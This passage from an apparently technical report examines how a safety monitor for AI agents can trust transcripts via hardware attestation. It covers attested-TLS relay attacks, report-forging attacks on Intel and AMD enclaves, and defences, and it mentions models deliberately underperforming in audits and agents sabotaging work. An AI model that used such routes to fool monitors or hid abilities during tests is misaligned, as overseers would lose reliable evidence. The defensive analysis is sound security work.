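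The outsiders still had to trust Google a lot. They couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because replacing Google's proprietary parts with open-source ones would have been too much work. They also couldn't reproduce the measurement of the enclave's operating system by rebuilding it. Google owned the model, ran the data centre and provided the service that signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

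The design also covers only the test. The enclave shuts down afterwards, and nothing links the results to the answers Google's customers receive. The third stage of Attestable Audits would provide that link. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost.

### What the proofs leave to the monitor

With the right data under the signature, an auditor can establish that a particular monitor judged a particular request and gave a particular verdict. Whether the verdict was any good depends on the monitor, and the monitors in these systems vary widely:

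| Monitor | What it looks for | Share of violations caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, as tested by Jin and colleagues | Unsafe content | 54% |
| Duddu and He's monitor | Leaks of private data | 75% to 98% |
| KNOX's language-model judge | Disclosures that break privacy law | 82% to 100% |
| KNOX's comparison with the plan | Tool calls that aren't in the plan | 100% |

The tests differ too much for a fair ranking. Duddu and He's figures are probably too high, since they count only the private details that an automated tool had already found. The last row has a perfect score because a computer can compare two hashes without error, whereas deciding whether an action is harmful takes judgement. None of these monitors was built to recognise sabotage by the agent itself, which a company would most want to catch if its coding agent lied about "archive".

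Safety scores have a similar weakness. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform in tests. If a model hides a dangerous ability during an audit, the enclave will sign the misleading score, and every later answer will carry it.

A signed hash of the monitor makes its accuracy easier to check. Without the hash, a company could submit a strong monitor for testing and run a weaker one. Duddu and colleagues suggest that verifiers confirm the hash and then test the same model on their own examples. Such testing is simple if the monitor's weights are public, but a company may prefer to keep its monitor secret so that attackers can't practise against it. Schnabl and colleagues say their method works for other kinds of AI system, so an auditor could in principle use it to score a secret monitor.

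## Tying the proof to the connection that carries the data

Suppose the monitor opens an encrypted connection to the model server, sends a nonce and receives a valid attestation report for the approved recorder. The connection could still end at an attacker's machine, which passed the nonce to the real recorder and returned the recorder's report as its own. The monitor would then accept whatever transcripts the attacker sent.

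### What TLS proves and what attestation proves

Most encrypted connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" web addresses. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the two machines agree on secret keys. When the monitor connects to the recorder using TLS 1.3, the handshake works roughly like this:

1. The monitor picks a secret number *x* and sends the public value *g*ˣ with a nonce.
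2. The recorder picks its own secret *y* and replies with *g*ʸ. Both sides can now compute the shared secret *g*ˣʸ, which an eavesdropper can't work out from the public values.
3. The recorder sends its certificate and signs the handshake with the matching private key.
4. Both sides confirm that they saw the same handshake and derive the keys that will encrypt the data.

The signature in step 3 proves that the other machine can use the private key for the company's certificate. It doesn't show what software that machine runs, and an administrator with a copy of the key could set up her own server. An attestation report shows which software a machine loaded, but not whether that machine is at the other end of the connection. A client needs both checks to apply to the same endpoint, as Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential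 Virtual Machines*.

Attested TLS is the general name for protocols that combine the two. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, groups them by when the hardware signs the report:

| When the hardware signs | What has to change, apart from the application | Attacks known in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the handshake | How the company issues or trusts certificates | Replay and diversion |
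| During the handshake | TLS itself | Diversion and relay |
| After the handshake | Nothing | None |

Researchers had not finished analysing the third approach, so the "none" in the last row is weaker evidence than a proof.

### Diversion attacks

A diversion attack connects the client to the wrong machine. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes such attacks on Intel's RA-TLS, which attests before the handshake, and on a draft standard that attests during it. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura published the analysis at AsiaCCS 2026. They blame unclear notions of identity, because the protocols don't specify whether the client is verifying a company, a machine or a piece of software.

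For example, an attacker might rent a confidential virtual machine and run the approved recorder on it. The measurement would be correct because the software is the same. If the monitor relied on the measurement alone, it could mistake this machine for the company's and receive an accurate transcript of the wrong agent while the company's agent deleted "archive".

Sardar (2025) presented results on eleven security goals to an IETF working group. A version of RA-TLS met four and the draft standard met five. Both protected the report's integrity and the secret keys, but neither authenticated the server properly or tied the report to a particular connection.

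The attacker has to be able to redirect the client's traffic. Gu and colleagues add that stealing a reusable credential, such as a certificate's private key, makes relay or substitution possible in some of these designs. Checking that the report comes from one of the company's own processors would help, but the monitor would need a trustworthy list of their identifiers, and participants in the IETF discussions have asked where it would get one.

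### Relay attacks

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) asked whether an attacker could still pass off another machine's report as its own in a version of the protocol with the diversion attacks already fixed. The ESORICS 2026 conference accepted their paper, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*.

They used ProVerif, a program that takes a formal description of a protocol and searches for ways an attacker could break a stated property. Their model covers TLS 1.3 with a fresh key exchange, in which the server proves what software it runs. In simplified form, the property is

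Client(*R*, *k*₁) ∧ Server(*R*, *k*₂) → *k*₁ = *k*₂

where ∧ means "and". If the client accepts report *R* on a connection with key *k*₁, and the attested server produced *R* on a connection with key *k*₂, the two keys must be the same. A relay breaks this rule because the attacker has one connection to the monitor and another to the recorder, with different keys.

The researchers tested the property at three levels:

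| Level | Key that the report must match | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The shared secret *g*ˣʸ | Both sides derive the later keys from it |
| 2 | The key for the client's handshake messages | It depends on both sides' opening messages |
| 3 | The key for the client's data | It protects the data itself |

A protocol that reaches level 3 also reaches the other two.

#### Seven ways to bind the report

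Each design puts a different value in the report's user-data field. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list the seven they tested and the known uses:

| Value in the report | Used by |
| --- | --- |
| The client's TLS nonce | |
| A separate attestation nonce | |
| An "early exporter", computed from the client's first message | |
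| The server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated AI design |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

Meta's AI service for WhatsApp originally used the TLS nonce alone. All seven designs allowed relay attacks. Sardar (2026) said in a message to the IETF, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, that none of them reached even level 1.

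The attacks don't all require the same access. If the report contains only a nonce, an attacker between the two machines can forward the nonce to a genuine enclave and return its report. The attacker must also pass any certificate check the client makes, but doesn't need a secret from the enclave.

If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. Sardar says a bug could leak the private key, or the company might install it from outside the enclave, leaving a copy elsewhere. Weak random numbers could also make a key guessable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that sometimes made AMD's Zen 5 processors produce insufficiently random values while reporting success, but say this doesn't show that any particular attested TLS product was compromised.

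Having to steal a key makes the attack much harder for a stranger, but it may not stop the model server's administrator, who could already have the key if the company installed its ordinary certificate in the enclave.

#### Why the timing matters

A report signed during the handshake can't include the key that will encrypt the data, because that key doesn't exist yet. The researchers propose changing the message in which the server signs the handshake, and this change would reach level 2. They believe attestation during the handshake can't reach level 3 on its own without breaking other properties of TLS.

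### Affected products

The best-documented case is CVE-2026-33697, a flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI on confidential data. The attestation report covers the server's temporary TLS key but not the connection, so anyone who extracts the key can redirect a session. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both Intel and AMD hardware. The flaw's official severity score is 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) shows that this score assumes the attacker has local access and the attack is difficult.

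The researchers told the vendor in October 2025, and Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the attacks in February 2026 and published an advisory in March. Two more advisories followed in August, both with a severity of 9.1. One concerns software that could accept an AMD report with an empty user-data field, in which case even a sound binding would have given no protection.

Edgeless Systems published its own advisory in July. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry group that Bursell directs, archived its vulnerable code that month, and the earlier IETF draft's authors withdrew their draft. In September, Privasys, another vendor, moved to attestation after the handshake, and Sardar and colleagues said that Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's service remained vulnerable.

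The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively in 2025, without using formal methods, and had not found the relay attack. This suggests that a conventional audit can miss this kind of error even when it finds many others.

Sardar and colleagues list 14 published vulnerability records and argue from their severity scores that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The records cover fewer than 14 distinct flaws, because three describe the same Cocos AI problem. The scores are also a poor basis for comparison, since some of the hardware attacks the researchers list have no score.

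### Disagreement over leaked keys

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the researchers broke one way of combining attestation with TLS, not attestation itself. This is correct, but the researchers' model assumes that the hardware works and that reports are genuine.

Van Lare is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. He recommends checking the enclave before any session exists, giving it a secret only if it passes, and building the connection from that secret. A machine that never received the secret can't join. But this still depends on the secret staying inside the enclave, so leaked keys remain a problem.

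Others defend attestation during the handshake. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, want the attestation report to include a value computed from the server's public key and both sides' opening messages, whose nonces prevent replays. Applications wouldn't need to change, and the client would know what it was talking to as soon as the handshake finished.

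Their design assumes that the server's private key is created in the enclave and never leaves it. If so, an attacker can forward the report but can't sign the handshake. Sardar and colleagues object that the value contains no shared secret, so an attacker who obtains the private key can still carry out a relay attack.

In *SEAT Working Group meeting*, the minutes of a March 2026 IETF session, Tschofenig and Sardar record a dispute over this assumption. Rudy, who works on Contrast, pointed out that a leaked private key needn't compromise everything. In TLS, someone who steals a certificate's private key already can't decrypt earlier sessions that used fresh key exchanges. Mihalcea asked why the analysis considered only a leak of the server's TLS key, when an enclave might leak a different key instead. Sardar answered that the attack works in that case and that he didn't rule out other leaks.

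Sardar's assumption seems more prudent for a monitor that must withstand insiders. Companies routinely copy certificate keys between machines and into backups, and the monitor can't tell from a report whether anyone has done this.

### Attestation after the handshake

Once the handshake is over, both sides can derive an *exported secret*, a value computed from the connection's own secrets for use outside TLS. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, propose including it in the report. The report would contain

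*b* = *H*(*pk* ‖ *E*)

where *pk* is the public key used for authentication and *E* is the exported secret, which also depends on a nonce. The monitor would work as follows:

1. It completes an ordinary TLS handshake with the recorder.
2. It sends a request containing a fresh nonce.
3. The recorder derives *E* from its side of the connection and obtains a hardware report containing *b*.
4. The monitor derives *E* from its own side, computes *b* and compares the two values.

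An attacker in the middle has two connections, which produce different values of *E*. The real recorder's report therefore won't match the monitor's connection, even if the attacker has stolen the certificate's private key. The monitor can also repeat the check during a long session.

At the March meeting, however, Jonathan Hoyland said his analysis of the underlying TLS mechanism found that successive proofs aren't linked. A monitor that repeats its check therefore can't assume that the second report came from the same device as the first. Sardar replied that measurements taken while the machine runs should provide the link, but his formal model treated those measurements as constants.

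#### No standard yet

Four of the five people who wrote the draft on attestation during the handshake also helped write the draft on attestation after it. Both drafts are before the IETF's SEAT working group. The group's charter, published on the IETF page *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires a binding between the attestation and the TLS 1.3 connection. The protocol may define extensions but may not change existing TLS messages or how TLS derives keys. The group must also work with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the specification.

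In March the chairs said the group would adopt a document on use cases before choosing a protocol. The group has since adopted that document, but the IETF's document list still shows both protocol drafts as individual proposals, each updated in September 2026. A company building a monitor now has to choose a design without an agreed standard.

### TLSLatch

TLSLatch, which Gu and colleagues published in September 2026, adds attestation to existing TLS connections without changing the application, its certificates or its TLS software. It is meant to prevent what they call an *endpoint-substitution relay*, in which an attacker reads a client's data on a substitute machine, then forwards the request to the real service so that everything appears normal.

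They describe two ways to carry out such a relay. Both require the attacker to pass the client's identity check. The first also requires a running enclave that the client would approve, and the second requires a copy of the secret that lets the real enclave receive data. In many older designs, the certificate's private key is used both to pass the identity check and to receive data, so stealing it is enough for the second method.

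TLSLatch instead has the hardware sign

*b* = *H*(role, group, *g*ʸ)

Here *role* identifies the server, *group* is the mathematical setting for the key exchange, and *g*ʸ is the server's public value for this connection. A program in the confidential virtual machine watches network traffic and requests a report only for a value that a local connection sent. On the client's machine, another program holds back outgoing data until the report passes verification, then stops intervening. Someone who steals the certificate's private key still doesn't know *y*, so they can't compute the connection's keys.

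The hardware produces this report during the handshake, and *g*ʸ is public. If Gu and colleagues are right, attestation during the handshake can therefore resist a stolen certificate key without putting a shared secret in the report. This seems to conflict with Sardar and colleagues' view that a shared secret is necessary. Gu and colleagues' argument is a written proof that assumes the operating system, the TLS software and the watching program all behave correctly. A formal model of TLSLatch would help settle the question.

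#### Measured cost

Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a server with a Hygon processor, which supports its own form of confidential virtual machine. The clients ran Linux, Windows and macOS.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| New connection and a 1-kilobyte request | 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds longer than ordinary TLS |
| New connection and a 64-megabyte transfer | 0.4% to 4.6% longer |
| 64 simultaneous requests on Linux, each with a new connection | 271 requests per second |
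| The same test with delayed, batched checks | 2,894 requests per second |

Batched checking ran at 94.1% of the speed of ordinary TLS, but checking every connection before use reduced throughput by about 91%. The bottleneck is the hardware, which took about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each report. That delay matters for a service with thousands of short connections, but much less for a recorder that keeps one connection open for an hour.

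In batched mode, the oldest connection in each batch waited an average of 4.4 to 4.7 seconds for confirmation. Like batched attestations, batched mode suits review after the fact better than live verdicts.

The tests don't show how TLSLatch would perform on Intel or AMD hardware. The security argument excludes resumed connections, a common shortcut that reuses keys from an earlier session. After a check succeeds, it isn't repeated while the connection stays open.

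### Accepting transcripts over an attested connection

In most of the published attacks, a client sends private data to the wrong machine. A monitor is also at risk from what it receives, since the attacker's machine can send it a fake transcript in which the agent never mentions "archive". The monitor should therefore complete the binding check before it accepts any transcript or activations.

The ProVerif results apply when the monitor connects to the recorder, which makes the recorder the server. If the recorder connects to the monitor instead, the client has to provide the proof, and the results don't cover that case. TLSLatch can attest both sides, which added 2.78 milliseconds to a small exchange.

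Many companies also decrypt TLS traffic at a gateway before passing it to the server inside. A report tied to the gateway's connection would provide no evidence about the recorder behind it. The company must either let the original connection through to the enclave or, as Gu and colleagues describe, run a second encrypted channel inside the first. Apple's Private Cloud Compute similarly encrypts requests to a key held by an attested machine.

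Signing each transcript with a key created in the enclave is a separate defence. An attacker who diverts the connection could still read or block transcripts but couldn't forge one without that key. An auditor needs the signature anyway because a saved copy of the TLS traffic, like a MAC, can't prove which end wrote the transcript.

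## Published attacks that forge attestation reports

The monitor trusts the recorder's signing key because an attestation report links that key to approved software. If an attacker can forge the report, the signatures and connections that depend on it no longer prove that they come from that software. Since September 2025, researchers have published several ways to forge these reports on Intel and AMD servers. Some require attaching a device to the machine, while others require only control of its software.

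### Why forgery is worse than a leak

A forged attestation report makes the monitor accept messages from software it never approved. An administrator could run a recorder that omits the engineer's note, and the monitor would treat its transcripts as authentic. Once those transcripts were in the log, their inclusion proofs would be valid too. An attack that only exposed data would let an outsider read the coding agent's transcripts and any customer records in them, which would be a serious breach of privacy, but the monitor would still receive genuine transcripts.

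Researchers who developed the TEE.fail attack said they could read a customer's data and "even provide you with incorrect output" while faking a successful attestation (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

A leak can also lead to forgery if it exposes a signing key. Skyfall, an attack on AMD processors that researchers disclosed in November 2026, can read protected data but not change it. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine that they had modified to pause at the right moment. Anyone who obtained the recorder's signing key this way could sign false transcripts without forging an attestation report.

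TEE.fail steals the key that signs attestation reports, so the attacker can claim any measurement from any computer. DDRop and Mior change the measurement that the key signs, without extracting the key from the hardware. Both can also switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode, which gives the host access to its memory.

### Attacks that need physical access

The physical attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a server and one of its memory modules. The data passing through it is encrypted, but the encryption on current servers has two weaknesses.

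#### Encryption that repeats itself

Intel and AMD servers use *deterministic* encryption, which in simplified form is

*C* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *p*)

where *p* is the data, *a* is its address in memory, *k* is a secret key and *C* is the encrypted result. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, *C* is identical both times.

Suppose a program repeatedly stores either "allow" or "hold" at one address in encrypted memory. Someone watching the memory can see when the value changes, even though they can't read the words. If they learn what one encrypted value stands for, they can recognise it whenever it returns. Signing programs read different stored values depending on the secret key, so recognising those values can reveal the key.

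Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers resisted this attack because they encrypted the same data differently on each write. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel dropped this protection on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel has indicated that a microcode update, which changes the processor's built-in instructions, can't fix the problem.

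#### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Two attacks from 2025 worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. One of them, WireTap, stole a signing key from an Intel SGX server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that this took under 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of hardware. WireTap's researchers used a forged report to join the test version of a privacy-focused blockchain and obtained a secret meant only for trusted machines.

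Battering RAM tampers with memory rather than only observing it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the attack maps several addresses to the same physical location and uses the overlap to extract secrets.

In October 2025, TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. This exposed Intel TDX and AMD's newest processors to attack. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system.

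Researchers extracted a key that Intel uses to vouch for other attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With it, they could sign any SGX or TDX report without using a TEE. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A monitor would have rejected those measurements, but an attacker could just as easily have copied the approved ones.

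The attack also undermined NVIDIA's protection for GPUs. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, then passed attestation while running workloads with no protection. They didn't have to break the GPU, because the forged Intel report covered the software supposed to be using it. They demonstrated this on two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, built with dstack, the shared component that some private AI services use.

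On AMD machines, researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's *ciphertext hiding* turned on. That feature stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it can't stop a device attached to the memory itself from doing so. A similar attack could expose the recorder's signing key.

#### DDRop and missing freshness

Memory encryption on these servers also doesn't guarantee freshness. The processor can check that data decrypts correctly, but not that it is the latest version. If a program overwrites a value and something prevents the new value from reaching memory, the processor later reads the old value, which decrypts normally, and detects no error.

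*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploits this weakness with an interposer that silently discards selected writes, so that old data stays in memory. The parts cost $159, excluding assembly and design research. Earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they had to slow the memory down, whereas DDRop runs at full speed. The attacker must control the host's software and have brief physical access to the machine to install the board, but can do everything else remotely.

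The most serious result for a monitor was on Intel TDX, where the researchers started their own virtual machine and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. Intel's hardware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. An administrator could use the same weakness to make her altered recorder look like the approved one, without extracting Intel's signing key from the processor.

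TDX has an optional mode with stronger memory protection, which didn't prevent this forgery but did prevent another attack. In the default mode, the researchers could switch someone else's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. They could then restore the original data, leaving the machine's attestation status unchanged.

DDRop also affects AMD SEV-SNP, but the forged measurement was specific to TDX. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers say theirs was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

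### Attacks through the host's software

A series of attacks by researchers at ETH Zurich showed that an administrator or intruder who controlled an AMD SEV-SNP host could forge attestation reports without physical access to the machine.

AMD's design relies on a separate security processor inside the chip, which starts the protection, keeps track of each confidential virtual machine and signs the attestation reports. The processor depends on connections and settings that the host could change. The attacks changed them to give the processor a false picture of memory.

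#### Mior

Mior, an attack that became public in November 2026, interferes with server start-up. The security processor normally fills in a table that records who owns each part of memory and what they may do with it. The researchers kept part of the table empty while start-up appeared to finish correctly. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own summary, describes a software-only attack that can read and change protected memory and forge valid reports.

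The attacker needs to control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine). The attack also requires an attached device such as a graphics card, which servers that run AI models usually have.

In one test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. In another, they turned on debugging for a virtual machine that had it disabled, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding on. The team tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They consider the two previous generations potentially affected, but had no setup for testing them.

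AMD lists a fix to its SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026. It planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December and to release fixes for embedded chips later. The attack became public before part of the fix was due, and customers must also wait for their server maker to distribute it.

#### Fabricked, Staleus and other relatives

Attacks before Mior had different causes but similar results. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, April 2026) showed that an attacker who controls the host's software could read and write a victim's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time.

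AMD had already released the main fixes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) dates the fixes to November 26, 2025 for its EPYC 9005 processors, December 2 for the 7003 series, and December 15 for the 8004 and 9004 series. Fixes for most embedded versions followed in January or February 2026. The fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior, which uses a separate flaw.

XCA's *Staleus* (June 2026) describes an attack that needs only control of the hypervisor. The attack makes the security processor work with out-of-date memory. *Staleus* reports that the attacker can forge the protected record that holds a virtual machine's attestation report and debug settings. The researchers confirmed this on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor.

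AMD says in *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* that a successful attack needs precise timing, but XCA reports a 100% success rate without any code running in the victim's machine. This suggests that a malicious hypervisor can arrange the timing reliably. AMD released fixes for the affected server processors on November 26 and December 15, 2025.

AMD also gives low severity scores to attacks that defeat the purpose of the product, with 5.9 out of 10 for Fabricked and 4.0 for Staleus. This is partly because the scoring system lowers the score when an attacker must already have high privileges. The recorder's TEE has to withstand a privileged administrator, so a low score shouldn't reassure the monitor's designers.

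Two other attacks belong to the same line of research. *RMPocalypse* (2025) affected all three AMD generations that support SEV-SNP. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made AMD's security processor write values the attacker chose.

These software attacks don't automatically carry over to Intel TDX, which has no equivalent security processor at the root of its protection. But *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software in November, among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed together.

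The table compares the best-documented attacks:

| Attack | Access needed | Platform | Result | Vendor response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical, with equipment under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Stolen key and forged reports | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical | Servers with DDR4 memory | Stolen secrets | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical, with equipment under $1,000, and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | On Intel, stolen attestation keys and forged reports; on AMD, stolen signing keys from a protected program | Out of scope, with no fix planned by AMD |
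| Fabricked, April 2026 | Administrative control of the host | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory access and forged reports | Main fixes from November 26 to December 15, 2025 |
| Staleus, June 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory access and forged attestation data | Main fixes on November 26 and December 15, 2025 |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access, $159 in parts, and control of the host | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | On TDX, a false measurement in a valid report | Disclosure coordinated with Intel and AMD |
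| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory access and a false measurement in a valid report | SEV firmware on August 12, 2026, and platform firmware planned for December |

### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD promises to protect customers from the host's software, so it fixes attacks that come through that software, but it doesn't promise to protect them from someone who can open the server. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the list of attackers a product is meant to resist. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a method that resembles Battering RAM. Intel had already placed WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope, and its *TEE.fail* (2025)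 says the TEE.fail research doesn't change that position.

AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model but fixed the firmware flaw as an extra precaution. A firmware flaw is much easier to repair than the memory encryption built into a chip.

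The researchers object that customers buy TEEs so they don't have to trust the people who run the machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the appeal of TEEs as separating who runs the chip from who secures it. But the company that runs the chip also controls access to the building. Chuang and colleagues found a clear gap between how TEEs are designed and how they are used, because the design depends on the operator for physical security while applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a rogue technician, someone in the supply chain or a government with legal powers could get the access DDRop needs.

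The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. According to the *Physical integrity* post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, attach it to a live server and recover the results without being caught. The post considers a secret legal order a quieter threat. It reports that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and require the recipient to keep the demand secret. It also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for their processors, which a government might try to obtain.

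The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing before moving to Apple in 2025. She considers it a mistake to treat the host as completely untrusted, because "no security layer has ever been bulletproof". She thinks confidential computing is useful because it makes it too expensive to force a cloud company to reveal customer data.

One reader replied that the post seemed to conclude that TEEs don't work and that people should simply trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author answered that a guarded data centre closes a specific gap by denying attackers physical access to the machine, but conceded that legal pressure remains a problem.

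Whether the vendors' threat model is adequate for a monitor depends on who might want to deceive it. An administrator at the software company probably can't open a server in someone else's data centre, and an AI agent can't attach a circuit board to one without a person's help, so the threat model may be adequate in both cases. It is much less adequate if an AI company runs models in its own data centre and wants to prove to a regulator that the monitor is on, because that company controls the guards, the technicians and the machine.

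### Defences

#### Requiring updated firmware

A fix protects the monitor only if the monitor rejects reports from machines without it. An attestation report includes firmware versions, and AMD lists the minimum version a verifier can require to exclude processors still vulnerable to Fabricked. The monitor should raise its minimum when a fix comes out, but doing so too early could cut off genuine servers whose makers haven't distributed the update.

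This works for Fabricked and should work for Mior once its fixes are complete. It doesn't work for TEE.fail, which stole keys from fully updated Intel machines. According to The Hacker News, TEE.fail recommends changing software so that repeated data is harder to recognise in memory, but expects this to be expensive.

#### Accepting only known processors

Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation reports or in the certificates that come with them. The monitor can keep a list of the software company's processors and reject reports from all others. If a stranger buys a second-hand server and steals its attestation key, the monitor will reject reports signed with that key because they identify a processor that isn't on the list.

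Chuang and colleagues describe lists as a way to limit trust to processors in places already known to be secure. A list doesn't help if the attacker steals the key from a listed machine. It also doesn't stop DDRop or Mior on a listed machine, because the processor is on the list even though the measurement is false.

#### Proving where a machine is

A monitor's operator may not know which processors a cloud company uses, and the company may replace them. Several schemes instead let someone vouch for a machine's location or owner.

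Cloud providers differ in whether they certify that a machine is theirs. The *Physical integrity* post explains that Amazon signs the reports from its Nitro Enclaves, which shows that the machine belongs to Amazon. Microsoft provides a certificate showing that a virtual machine runs in Azure, but the hardware measurement covers Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's system. Google had no comparable signature for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines. Its published firmware could run on a private server and produce a TDX report that looked the same as one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on the problem, and already signed reports for a separate service that runs customers' containers.

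Other schemes try to cover more machines:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | Only for SEV-SNP, and mainly for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Only for SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud company, through a separate security component | Adds about 300 to 550 milliseconds and another component that could fail |
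| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of independent organisations | Slow registration, which can include visits by witnesses |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that issues its own certificates | Depends on that organisation's physical security |

The *Physical integrity* post described Intel's tools for ownership endorsements as unreleased, but Sakurai reported in September 2026 that Intel now ships them with its attestation software. Proof of Cloud is at an earlier stage. When the post appeared, only human witnesses were checking machines, and outsiders couldn't yet search the alliance's public registry.

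#### TEE Anchor

Sakurai, who works at the confidential computing company Acompany, proposed TEE Anchor as a simpler option that works with several manufacturers' processors. For the coding agent's server, it would work like this:

1. The software company reads the processor's identifier from evidence that the manufacturer has signed.
2. The company issues a certificate containing that identifier.
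3. The monitor checks the server's attestation report as usual.
4. The monitor checks the company's certificate and confirms that both contain the same identifier.

The company can revoke the certificate if it sells the server or discovers an intrusion, without waiting for Intel or AMD. This would also make it easier to keep the list of approved processors up to date.

Sakurai built a prototype and repeated each measurement at least 200 times. The extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, or 36% of the ordinary verification time. On SGX it added about 5.5 milliseconds, but only 4.5% of the ordinary verification time, which already included contacting a Microsoft service. Issuing a certificate took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. These delays are small enough to ignore if the monitor checks the server once per connection.

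The tests measured speed, not resistance to attack. The prototype also covers Arm's TEE, but Sakurai tested that on emulated hardware because no production machines were available. In his security argument, he assumes attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, and he explicitly excludes insiders and supply-chain tampering. He argues that TEE Anchor would also reduce the risk of relay attacks on attested connections, again assuming keys don't leak in other ways.

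The certificate therefore helps the software company's own monitor guard against an outsider with a stolen key. It gives a regulator little protection against the company itself, which could certify a machine that its own technician has altered. A certificate from an independent data centre would be stronger evidence, because the company would need the data centre's help to carry out a physical attack.

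#### Using more than one operator

The *Physical integrity* post also suggests running the same workload with several independent operators. If one returns a false result, an honest operator's different result can expose it. This makes forgery harder, but gives more organisations a chance to leak the data. A company could have two operators run the monitor and require both to answer "allow" before the command runner deletes "archive". The company would then have to send both operators the coding agent's transcripts, including any customer records in them.

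## Failures in the software and settings around an enclave

An attacker doesn't need to forge an attestation report if the approved software has a vulnerability, or if the service handles data outside the enclave's protection. In November 2026, break-ins came to light at Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that run AI models in TEEs, and a researcher reported a flaw in the encryption of a third service, Venice. All three sell private inference, in which the provider runs a model without being able to read the customer's prompts. They depend on the same kind of attestation that a safety monitor would.

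### Phala's bypassed protection

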